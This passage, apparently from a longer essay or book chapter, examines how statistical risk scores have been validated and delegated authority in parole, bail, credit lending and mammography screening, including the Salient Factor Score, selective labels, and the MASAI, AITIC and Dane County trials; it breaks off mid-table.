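Schuessler reports that two sociologists, Ohlin and Duncan, made this calculation for 22 published tables and found an average improvement of 16%. Most prisoners had middling scores, and the tables were of little use in predicting how they would do. In 1934 a researcher named Laune asked inmates to guess how 150 fellow prisoners they knew personally would do on parole. By 1950 outcomes were available for 110 of those prisoners, and the inmates' guesses were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method.

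### Illinois puts the tables to use

Illinois began using experience tables in 1933. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) explains that a sociologist gave the parole board each applicant's statistical chance of violating parole. The board also read reports from a psychiatrist and a parole officer, interviewed the prisoner, and considered how the public felt about the case. Burgess warned against using the tables "too mechanically", and the board did not delegate any decisions to them.

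Parole officers also received the predictions, and Burgess saw it as their job to prevent the predicted failures. This was a sensible use of a risk score, but it makes the score harder to validate. If an officer watches a high-risk man closely and he stays out of trouble, the prediction looks wrong even if he would have failed without the close supervision.

After three years, Burgess considered the tables a success. At one institution, violations were 40% below the number expected, or 18.8% below after allowing for the board's preference for safer prisoners. Burgess partly credited better supervision and more effective criminal justice, but the figures could also mean that the tables had started to overestimate risk.

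Later checks support that less flattering explanation. Illinois produced a new table in 1938 based on people paroled between 1925 and 1935. Schuessler describes a study by Hakeem of 1,108 people paroled in 1939 and 1940, whose violation rates were about 13% lower on average than the table predicted. Ohlin then followed 8,013 people paroled from 1936 to 1944 and also found significantly fewer violations than expected.

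The rates fell throughout the table, so the table may still have ranked prisoners usefully even as its calibration got worse. A board that refused parole to everyone the table placed above a fixed level of risk would have kept too many people in prison.

Ohlin found a way to update the table without waiting out a five-year parole period. The number of people who violated parole in their first year was a stable share of the number who eventually did. Suppose 60% of violators do so in the first year. If 12 of 100 recent parolees with a certain score have violated parole after a year, about 20 of the 100 will eventually do so (12 / 0.6). This method corrected the predicted rates reasonably well, but it could not make the factors better at separating violators from others.

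In another case the ranking itself broke down, and much faster. In the 1930s Barkev Sanders built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934 and tested it on 2,838 parolees released in the following six months. In the first group, violation rates rose steadily as scores got worse, but in the second the pattern was erratic, possibly because the first group's pattern was partly due to chance.

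### The federal Salient Factor Score

By the 1970s, the US Board of Parole wanted a statistical tool that would affect its decisions on federal prisoners. It first tried just showing its members a prisoner's predicted chance of success on parole. From November 1971 to June 1972, researchers put an experience table with this prediction in case files selected by the last digit of the prisoner's number. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, which administered the project, found that members who did not see the table estimated the average chance of success at 61%, compared with 71% in the table.

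Seeing the table brought members' estimates closer to it in individual cases, but their average estimate stayed at about 61% because they were more willing to revise down than up. How long they kept prisoners in prison also became more closely related to the score. But asking members to write down their own estimate of risk, without showing them the table, had almost the same effect, so putting a prediction in the file was evidently a weak way to change the Board's decisions.

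In October 1972 the Board began a pilot at five prisons in the Northeast, which had about a fifth of its caseload. Pairs of hearing examiners now looked up each case in a grid, with the seriousness of the offence on one side and the prisoner's score on the other. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency gives these ranges for adults, in months to serve before release:

| Offence severity | Very good risk (9–11 points) | Good risk (6–8) | Fair risk (4–5) | Poor risk (0–3) |
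|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low to moderate | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
| Moderate | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

A sixth category, for the most serious offences, had too few cases to set a range. For vehicle theft, a moderate offence, a prisoner rated a good risk would normally serve 16 to 20 months and one rated a poor risk 24 to 30.

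The months in the parole grid came from the Board's own past decisions. Researchers took the median time that each type of prisoner had served, smoothed the figures by eye, and added a range on either side whose width they admitted was arbitrary. Accurate risk predictions could therefore justify putting prisoners into different columns, but not how many extra months a poor risk should serve. The Board already held riskier prisoners longer, and the grid made that policy explicit and more consistent.

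Examiners could go outside the range if they explained what was unusual about the case, such as exceptionally good or bad conduct in prison. In the first four months, 63% of their initial recommendations fell within the range. Another 12.8% were one to three months below it, partly because examiners wanted to give prisoners more time to prepare for release.

The Board adopted a revised score nationally in November 1973. Hoffman and Beck built it from the records of 902 people who left federal prisons in the first half of 1970 (*Parole Decision-Making*, 1974). They tested 66 facts and combinations of facts, and kept nine that predicted success in the two years after release. They rejected some useful predictors, including arrests that had not led to a conviction, on ethical grounds.

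Prisoners could get up to two points for having few earlier convictions and up to two for having few earlier spells in custody. Each of the other seven factors was worth one point:

- a first spell in custody at 18 or older
- a current offence that did not involve car theft
- no earlier parole violation
- no dependence on heroin, cocaine or barbiturates
- a high school education
- at least six months of work or full-time study in the last two years of freedom
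- a plan to live with a spouse or children

For example, a man with one prior conviction and no prior time in custody gets three points for his record. If he left school early and plans to live alone but meets the other five conditions, his total is eight points and he counts as a good risk.

The national rules also gave examiners two ways to depart from the guidelines. They could accept the score but choose a release date outside the range, if they explained why and another examiner approved. Or, if they thought the score was substantially wrong about the prisoner's risk, they could replace it with their own assessment and explain why in writing. The second option suits cases like Meehl's broken leg.

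### A score that kept working

Hoffman and Beck validated the score on 1,581 other people released in 1970, with these results:

| Risk category | Success, 902 cases used to build the score | Success, 1,581 validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| Good | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Fair | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Poor | 49.8% | 55.4% |

The risk groups stayed in the same order, although more than half of the "poor" risks succeeded. The researchers measured accuracy with the Mean Cost Rating, which equals twice the AUC minus one. The rating fell from 0.36 to 0.32, equivalent to a drop in AUC from 0.68 to 0.66. That is well below the figure for Burgess's table, but it comes from a proper validation.

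Unlike earlier samples, this one included people who had left prison at the end of their sentences as well as those released on parole, so the researchers could see what happened to many prisoners whom the Board had refused to release early. The two groups' outcomes were still not perfectly comparable, though the mismatch was small, because only people under supervision could return to prison for breaking its rules.

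A validation on people released in the same year cannot show how long a score will stay accurate, and Hoffman and Beck said that the Salient Factor Score would need regular retesting. In *Salient Factor Score Validation* (1976), they applied it to people released in 1972. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) reports that the score still identified those at high risk. A check on 1,260 people released in 1976 found that success rates within each score group had remained stable, though it followed them for only a year and covered only certain cities.

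The longest test used the version that the Parole Commission, the Board's successor, introduced in 1981. Researchers compared large samples of people released in 1970–72, 1978 and 1987, following each person for three years. The score remained accurate in all three samples. *Recidivism Among Federal Prisoners Released in 1987* (Harer, 1994) found that 17.4% of the "very good" risks in a sample of 1,205 had an arrest or a parole revocation within three years, compared with 71.4% of the "poor" risks. These rates look worse than the 1970 rates mainly because Hoffman and Beck counted a new offence only if it led to a sentence of at least 60 days, and followed people for only two years.

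The score's stability shows that validations do not always go out of date. The Commission revised the score several times, mostly by dropping factors and relying more on criminal history. But the 1981 version still worked on people released in 1987, so revision cannot explain all of the stability.

A likelier explanation is that the mix of prisoners changed. Harer found that 51.5% of people released in 1970 reoffended within three years, against about 40% of those released in 1978, 1980, 1982 and 1987. The 1970 group contained an unusually large number of young car thieves. The original score counted car theft and early custody against a prisoner, so a fall in the number of young car thieves would mostly change how many prisoners fell into each risk category, not necessarily the reoffending rate within a category. This was covariate shift, under which a prognostic score can often remain accurate.

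In Illinois around 1940, by contrast, people with the same score had become less likely to violate parole. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar change in a long-running study of children from Chicago. The researchers trained models on older birth cohorts to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24, then applied them to younger cohorts. The models consistently overestimated the younger cohorts' chance of arrest, whatever the type of model or set of facts used. The error appeared in every racial group and among the people at highest risk.

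Arrests had become less common among the younger cohorts, so a fixed threshold would have classified too many of them as dangerous. Scores do not always decay this way, as the federal score's record shows, but an agency cannot tell in advance which kind of change it will face.

The US Sentencing Commission also used the federal score to build a tool that it adopted without validating first. When Congress moved to abolish parole for new federal offences, the Commission needed a measure of criminal history for its sentencing guidelines. Maxfield and colleagues explain that it had no time to test a new one, so it adapted parts of the Salient Factor Score and reasoned that the new measure would keep much of the score's accuracy. It left out age for policy reasons, although age predicts reoffending. The new measure still seems to have worked. In Harer's sample, reoffending ranged from 19.0% in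 its lowest risk group to 74.5% in its highest.

Accurate risk scores do not by themselves show that holding high-risk people longer makes them less likely to reoffend. Harer found that 41.0% of people who had served six months or less reoffended, as did 42.1% of those who had served more than 37 months. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the extra months the grid imposed prevented crime mostly by keeping people locked up.

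### The outcomes nobody sees

Burgess's records showed outcomes only for prisoners who had been released. This problem, called selective labels, can make a tool look safe when it is not. Suppose 500 prisoners have the same criminal record. At their hearings, the board learns that 250 of them have a supportive family and releases them, and 50 (20%) reoffend. The board keeps the other 250 in prison. If released, 150 of them (60%) would have reoffended, but no one can observe this.

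A researcher who has the criminal records but not the family information will conclude that people with this record have a 20% risk of reoffending. Testing the tool on more of the board's releases will confirm the figure. But if the state lets the tool decide and releases all 500 people, 200 of them (40%) will reoffend. The 20% figure was accurate for people the board had already screened, and letting the tool decide removes that screening.

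*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial solution to the problem of missing outcomes, using bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, and some judges release many more people than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The outcomes of the additional people whom lenient judges release can then help fill in those missing for people whom strict judges jail.

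Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict one releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and have an algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail. If six of those ten were among the 18 who failed to return, 12 failures remain among the 80 still free. The algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

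This method depends on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. It also assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information that the algorithm lacks. The lenient judge's first ten decisions to jail someone are included in the algorithm's results, so if that judge is unusually perceptive, the judge's skill is counted as the algorithm's. The method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges do, so it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released defendants whom even the most lenient judges keep in jail.

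The study's main estimates are larger but also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They suggest that an algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. The evidence against the judges is still strong, since they released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. But the estimates are for an algorithm that decides alone, and judges who are only shown a risk score often depart from it.

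The choice of outcome also affects how accurate judges appear. New York law required judges to consider whether a defendant would return to court, so failure to appear was a reasonable test. But a judge who was also trying to prevent violence might release some people likely to miss a hearing and jail others likely to attend, and would look less accurate by this measure.

### When a score bars the hearing

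Louisiana has given a risk score more power than Illinois or the federal Board did. The score, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), was meant to help prison staff choose rehabilitation programmes. Under a 2024 law, prisoners it rates as moderate or high risk cannot have a parole hearing.

Richard Webster (2025) reported in *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a "Moderate Risk"*, an investigation for ProPublica and Verite News, that about 13,000 people had such ratings. They made up nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. The score uses facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as work history and age at first arrest. The man in the title also used a wheelchair. His disabilities are close to a real-life "broken leg", a fact outside the formula that justifies overriding its prediction. Federal examiners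 in 1973 could have overridden his score, but the Louisiana board could not hear his case.

Supporters of the state's 2024 sentencing changes defended them as "truth in sentencing", meaning that victims and the public should be able to rely on the sentence a court announces. That is an argument for less parole in general, not for letting a score decide who may ask for it. Evidence that TIGER predicts better than an older assessment would not be enough to justify that use either. A false alarm might have put someone in a class they did not need when the score was used to assign programmes, but it can now keep them in prison for years longer, so the old threshold between low and moderate risk needs a new justification.

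The bar also makes the score harder to check. Prisoners with moderate ratings are no longer paroled, so the state will stop learning how they behave on parole. It can still follow those who leave at the end of their sentences, but they will be older and return home under different conditions.

### Credit scorecards and rejected applicants

A credit scorecard works much like an experience table. The lender gives points for facts such as payment history, current debts and time in a job, adds them up, and approves applicants above a cutoff. The main difference is that the points are usually set by a statistical model, so that equal increases in the score multiply the odds of repayment by the same factor.

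For example, a lender might set 600 points to mean that 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, with every 20 extra points doubling those odds. At 620 points the odds are then 60 to 1. If a good loan earns $300 and a default costs $6,000, the lender breaks even at odds of 20 to 1. The cutoff is

600 + 20 × log₂(20 / 30) ≈ 588

If a recession halves the odds of repayment at every score, the break-even cutoff rises by 20 points and loans just above the old cutoff lose money.

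Lenders also have selective labels, because they see repayment only for the applicants they approve. They try to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. The simplest method fits a model to approved borrowers and uses it to predict outcomes for the rest. This assumes that approved and rejected people with the same recorded facts carry the same risk, which is doubtful if a loan officer rejected some of them for reasons not in the file. A lender can sometimes get better evidence from credit bureaus, which may show whether a rejected applicant repaid a similar loan elsewhere.

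The most reliable method is to approve a random sample of people whom the scorecard would reject. With the figures above, if a lender approves 200 such applicants and 15% default, it loses $180,000 on the 30 bad loans and earns $51,000 on the other 170. The experiment costs $129,000, but it produces outcome data that modelling cannot. A parole board would find it much harder to justify a similar experiment, because its mistakes would harm other people.

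US law sets standards for credit scoring that go beyond a good initial test. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, defines a category of credit scoring system called "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period. The lender must validate the system by accepted statistical methods, then revalidate it periodically and adjust it as needed to keep it predictive. A lender may start with a system built on other lenders' data, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them.

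A credit scoring system that qualifies as sound may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, provided that it does not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. A lender relying on judgment has less room to consider age. The law therefore gives a validated system some authority that it withholds from a loan officer, but only while the system continues to meet the standard.

The regulation sets no fixed interval for revalidation. Its official commentary suggests comparing delinquency rates across score ranges, in effect making a new experience table, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble the original ones. The second check is faster because it doesn't require waiting for defaults, but it detects only changes in the mix of applicants and can miss concept shift, such as the one that affected mortgages in the 2000s.

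Validation shows that a scorecard can rank borrowers, but not whether using it makes money for the lender. *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studies a large car-finance company as it introduced automated scoring, and estimates that scoring raised profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the rest from offering larger loans to safer ones. Profits also became more similar across the company's dealerships, which suggests that the score was replacing local knowledge that had varied in quality.

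## Randomised and paired trials of delegated decisions

Researchers can use past records to measure how well a tool ranks borrowers or prisoners, but they need a trial to learn what happens when the tool starts to affect decisions. In a randomised trial, they assign each case by chance to one of two decision methods, then compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

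Random assignment avoids the problem of selective labels. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 500 prisoners with the same record, chance had sent 250 to the board and 250 to the tool. The board would have released only the 125 or so with supportive families, of whom 25 would have reoffended. The tool would have released all 250, of whom 100 would have reoffended. Researchers would clearly see the danger of relying on the tool, even if they never learned about the families.

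A trial can measure effects that an accuracy figure leaves out, such as whether staff follow the tool and whether their decisions change outcomes. Older mammography software had good results in tests but disappointing results in use. A paired trial applies both methods to every case, as in the comparisons of experts and formulas. Because each person benefits from both methods, researchers cannot attribute that person's later outcome to either one.

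### A car lender that ran both methods at once

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a US lender that fully delegated some of its decisions. The company buys loans from car dealers, and in 2013 it launched software that could assess an application and set the terms of a bid without a person. It kept its human underwriters and gave each application an equal chance of going to them or to the software. Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications were randomly assigned this way, resulting in about 140,000 loans.

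The human-underwritten loans earned an average profit of 26.4% of the money invested. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more. They also defaulted 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) less often, which implies a default rate of about 21.9% rather than 23.5%, even though their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

The researchers had no data on applications that either method turned down, but this matters less than in the Freddie Mac study. Both methods drew from the same pool, so the lender could compare the two resulting sets of loans. The sets need to be about the same size, because a method could raise its average profit by taking only the best loans. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), reports that the sizes were similar. Indarte (2021), in a discussion also called *Rise of the Machines*, still wanted data on the rejected applicants to check that the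 lottery had been fair.

People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The software did better on riskier and more complex loans, especially near a limit in the lender's rules. High-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Human underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans just under that limit. In that range, the software's loans were 27.9% more profitable than the human underwriters' loans, and their default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower.

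The underwriters had a reason to favour these loans. Dealers chose among bids from several lenders, and a loan just under the limit could carry a more attractive rate. Indarte points out that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Some of the software's advantage therefore probably came from having no commission to earn, and the lender might have gained part of that advantage by paying its underwriters differently. A comparison of accuracy would have missed this, because underwriters asked only to predict defaults would not be competing for contracts.

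Borrowers were still repaying many of the loans when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers had to project the remaining payments. Among 18,887 loans old enough to have reached the end of their term, the software's advantage was a similar 2.5 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the US had no recession between 2013 and mid-2019, and COVID-19 had not yet disrupted car lending. The lottery ensured that people and software faced the same economy, but it could not test how either would do in a different one. According to the draft, managers grew more confident in the software and gave it a larger share of applications near the end.

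### MASAI and the choice of a margin

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial, used software to decide which scans needed only one radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

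The software, Transpara 1.7, scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, which fits the trial's reported 44% fall in workload. A radiologist still read every scan, so the software could not clear anyone alone.

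The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Removing a second reader could cause more cancers to be missed, which would raise this rate.

A method that saves nearly half of radiologists' reading can be worth using even if it finds no more cancers, provided that it does not miss many more. Researchers can test this with a non-inferiority trial. Before seeing the results, they set a margin, the largest worsening they will accept. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new method is non-inferior if the worst end of that range is within the margin. A result of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence, because a small trial can easily fail to detect a large harm.

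MASAI's non-inferiority margin was 20%. The AI group had 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000), and the standard group had 93 among 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed because the interval's upper limit was below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That is the difference the researchers observed, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The same caution applies to the lower counts of large cancers (38 against 48) and aggressive types (43 against 59). The trial gives good evidence that the AI method is not much worse on this measure, but does not establish that it is better.

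The margin is a value judgment, like the threshold for treating a patient. The trial's designers accepted a possible 20% increase on the standard rate of interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women, in exchange for a large saving of radiologists' time. If the two methods are equal, halving the margin to 10% would require a trial with roughly four times as many women.

The evidence of a benefit is stronger for cancers found at screening. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% in the standard group (262 of 355). Most of the increase came from extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had found the same 338 cancers but had as many interval cancers as the standard group (93), its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 of 431).

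Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared after the two-year follow-up if screening had missed them, and some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The next rounds of screening should help show how many of these early diagnoses were useful.

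### AITIC and scans that no radiologist reads

AITIC, a Spanish trial led by the radiologist Esperanza Elías-Cabot, went further by testing an AI strategy in which scans that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reader. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024.

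The trial was paired, so two radiologists also read every woman's scan in the standard way. If the software cleared a scan that contained a cancer, they could still find it. This made it much safer to test a method that might miss cancers, and let the researchers compare the two strategies on the same women.

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. If two people read every remaining scan, the software must have cleared nearly 20,000 women. Cancer detection rose by 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

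Recalls of women for more tests rose by 14.8%, and the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test on this measure. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but mistakenly calls the result non-inferior.

This failure does limited damage, because the AI strategy's extra recalls found cancer about as often as standard recalls did. For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy recalled seven more than standard reading and found one more cancer, which is six unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer. Standard reading recalled 48 women per 1,000 and found 6.3 cancers, or nearly seven unnecessary recalls for each cancer. A screening programme that accepts that ratio has little reason to reject the AI strategy, although it needs enough clinic time to see the additional women.

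The extra cancers were presumably found through AI support on the remaining third, or because radiologists concentrated better on fewer and riskier scans. Clearing scans cannot have found any directly, because a scan that nobody reads cannot lead to a diagnosis. The net gain could therefore hide some cancers that standard readers found and the software cleared. A clinic that kept human readers for every scan and used the software only for support might find at least as many cancers, but would lose most of the saving in work.

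The results also depended on the type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%.

Because every woman in AITIC had both kinds of reading as a safeguard, the trial could not measure how many interval cancers would occur if a clinic stopped standard reading and relied on the software's all-clears. MASAI measured interval cancers after its changes took effect, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

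### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that only gave advice. The PSA uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula, adapted to the county's policies, turns the scores and the flag into a recommendation for cash bail or for a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying.

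From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials at first hearings saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen set of cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that seeing the PSA moved officials' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58% when they did not.

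These changes made no detectable difference to what defendants did. With the PSA, 28% committed a new offence, compared with 27% without it. There were also no significant differences in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the PSA ranked defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail seemed to have little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few offences by changing who had to pay, and comparing accuracy would not have revealed this.

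Before these results were available, the county announced that it would produce the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The final report came four years later. Its findings are fairly typical, since Dyevre (2026) concludes from a review of the research in *Man and Machine* that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

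### Would the score have done better alone?

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial to estimate what would have happened if the PSA had decided cases, which no court allowed. It analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Judges did not see the PSA in 943 of these cases. They set cash bail in 25% of them, while following the PSA would have led to cash bail in 36%.

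In 195 of these cases the judge chose a signature bond and the PSA recommended bail. Researchers can see how these defendants behaved, so they know whether the judge or the PSA was right. In another 89 cases the judge set bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved without bail. Researchers can still calculate the best and worst possible results for the PSA.

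Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of the 195 committed a violent offence. The PSA was then right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, so it made 155 more errors than the judge. If none of the 89 would have committed a violent offence, the PSA avoided 89 of the judge's errors but still made 66 more overall. If all 89 would have, it made 244 more, so the PSA does worse in either case. The actual analysis narrows the range further by using the cases in which judges saw the PSA.

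Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have performed worse than the judges, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Showing judges the PSA did not improve their accuracy. The researchers also gave the facts used by the PSA to Llama 3, an older language model, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judges.

These results are weaker evidence for human judgment than they seem, because they depend on how one weighs unnecessary bail against releasing someone who then offends or misses court. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that judges are clearly better at preventing violence if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence after release. If a violent offence is more than about three times as bad as unnecessary bail, the comparison is inconclusive. For missed court dates, judges are clearly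 better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. But the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting.

Counting both errors equally also favours leniency here, because only about 5% of defendants committed a new violent offence. Giving everyone a signature bond would have been wrong in roughly 5% of cases, while judges who set bail in 25% of cases must have been wrong in at least about 20%.

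Kleinberg and colleagues' analysis of New York bail decisions was much more favourable to algorithms. It compared judges with a model trained on local data, at the same release rate. The Dane County study tested both the score's ranking and its threshold for bail, and a higher threshold would have avoided some of the unnecessary bail. That study also looked for a class of cases in which judges should follow the PSA. It found one only where the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present, and the guaranteed improvement was just 0.4 percentage points.

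### Sites, versions and years

The four trials differ in how much authority the tool had and in what happened when it was wrong.

| Trial | What the tool decided | Main outcomes | Place and period | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | Whether to bid for a loan, and on what terms | Profit and defaults | One lender, 40 US states, 2013–2019 | Lender's own software |
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read a scan | Interval cancers | Four Swedish sites, screening in 2021–2022 | Transpara 1.7 |
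| AITIC | Which scans needed no reader, with standard reading as a safeguard | Workload, cancers found, recalls | Spain, 2022–2024 | Transpara 1.7 |
| Dane County | Nothing; judges could ignore its advice | New offences, missed court dates, days in jail | One Wisconsin county, 2017–2019 | PSA with the county's own formula |

Only the car lender let its software decide cases on its own, and it bore much of the cost of bad loans itself. Its result is good evidence for automating similar loans at that company in similar years. It is weaker evidence for automating small-business lending, where Indarte suggests that information that is hard to put in a form may matter more.

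MASAI supports replacing the second reader for most women, but not removing the remaining radiologist. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started using MASAI's method. All the women in the trial were scanned on one type of machine, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a clinic with newer staff cannot assume the same result. Recall habits also differ between countries. An interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found that MASAI's radiologists recalled about 2% of women, less than half the rate in AITIC.

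*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises ScreenTrustCAD, another paired trial with evidence on removing radiologists. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which counted as non-inferior. The review also pools detection rates from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean trial, but advises against using the result because the three trials were designed to answer different questions. A clinic choosing between one reader and none needs results from a trial of that particular change rather than an average over several trials.

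Software updates make these results harder to apply to newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The update seems to be an improvement, but MASAI's rule of sending every scan scored 10 to two readers would now select a different set of scans.

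A screening programme cannot easily follow 100,000 women for two years every time the software changes. It could run smaller comparisons of each version with the previous one, but the increases allowed by non-inferiority margins can compound. If three successive updates each raised interval cancers by just under 20%, each could meet MASAI's standard, but the final rate would be about 70% above the original (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

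## Medical tools that performed worse in use than in testing

Radiologists in the United States began using an earlier kind of mammography software more than twenty years before MASAI and AITIC. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a scan that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD in 1998. In 2008 radiologists used it for about three-quarters of screening mammograms paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. But the largest studies of ordinary practice found no improvement in accuracy.

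### Mammogram software and its test sets

The early evidence for software that marks possible cancers on mammograms came from test sets, which are collections of old scans with known diagnoses. In *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000), Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues collected 427 earlier scans of women whose cancer a later screen had found. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of the scans had warranted calling the woman back for more tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of these (77%), so radiologists who acted on every correct mark would have found most of these cancers earlier.

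But a test like this measures whether the software marks a cancer, not whether a radiologist will act on the mark. In real screening, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer, and the software puts several marks on a typical scan. The most optimistic estimate was that CAD would help radiologists find 20% more cancers, or about one more per 1,000 women. To find that one, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

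In some early clinical studies, radiologists recorded their opinion without the software and then looked again with it. Such studies can show that the software's marks draw attention to overlooked cancers. But because the radiologists had to commit to an unaided reading first, the studies can't test whether radiologists search less carefully when they use the software from the start.

Medicare payments seem to have influenced the adoption of computer-aided detection (CAD) more than evidence did. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2012 radiologists in a large group of US practices used it for 83% of screening mammograms. CAD was costing the country more than $400 million a year.

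### What happened in ordinary practice

Two large comparisons tested CAD in everyday use. The first, published in 2007, covered 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. The second, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009.

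| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Same facilities, with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
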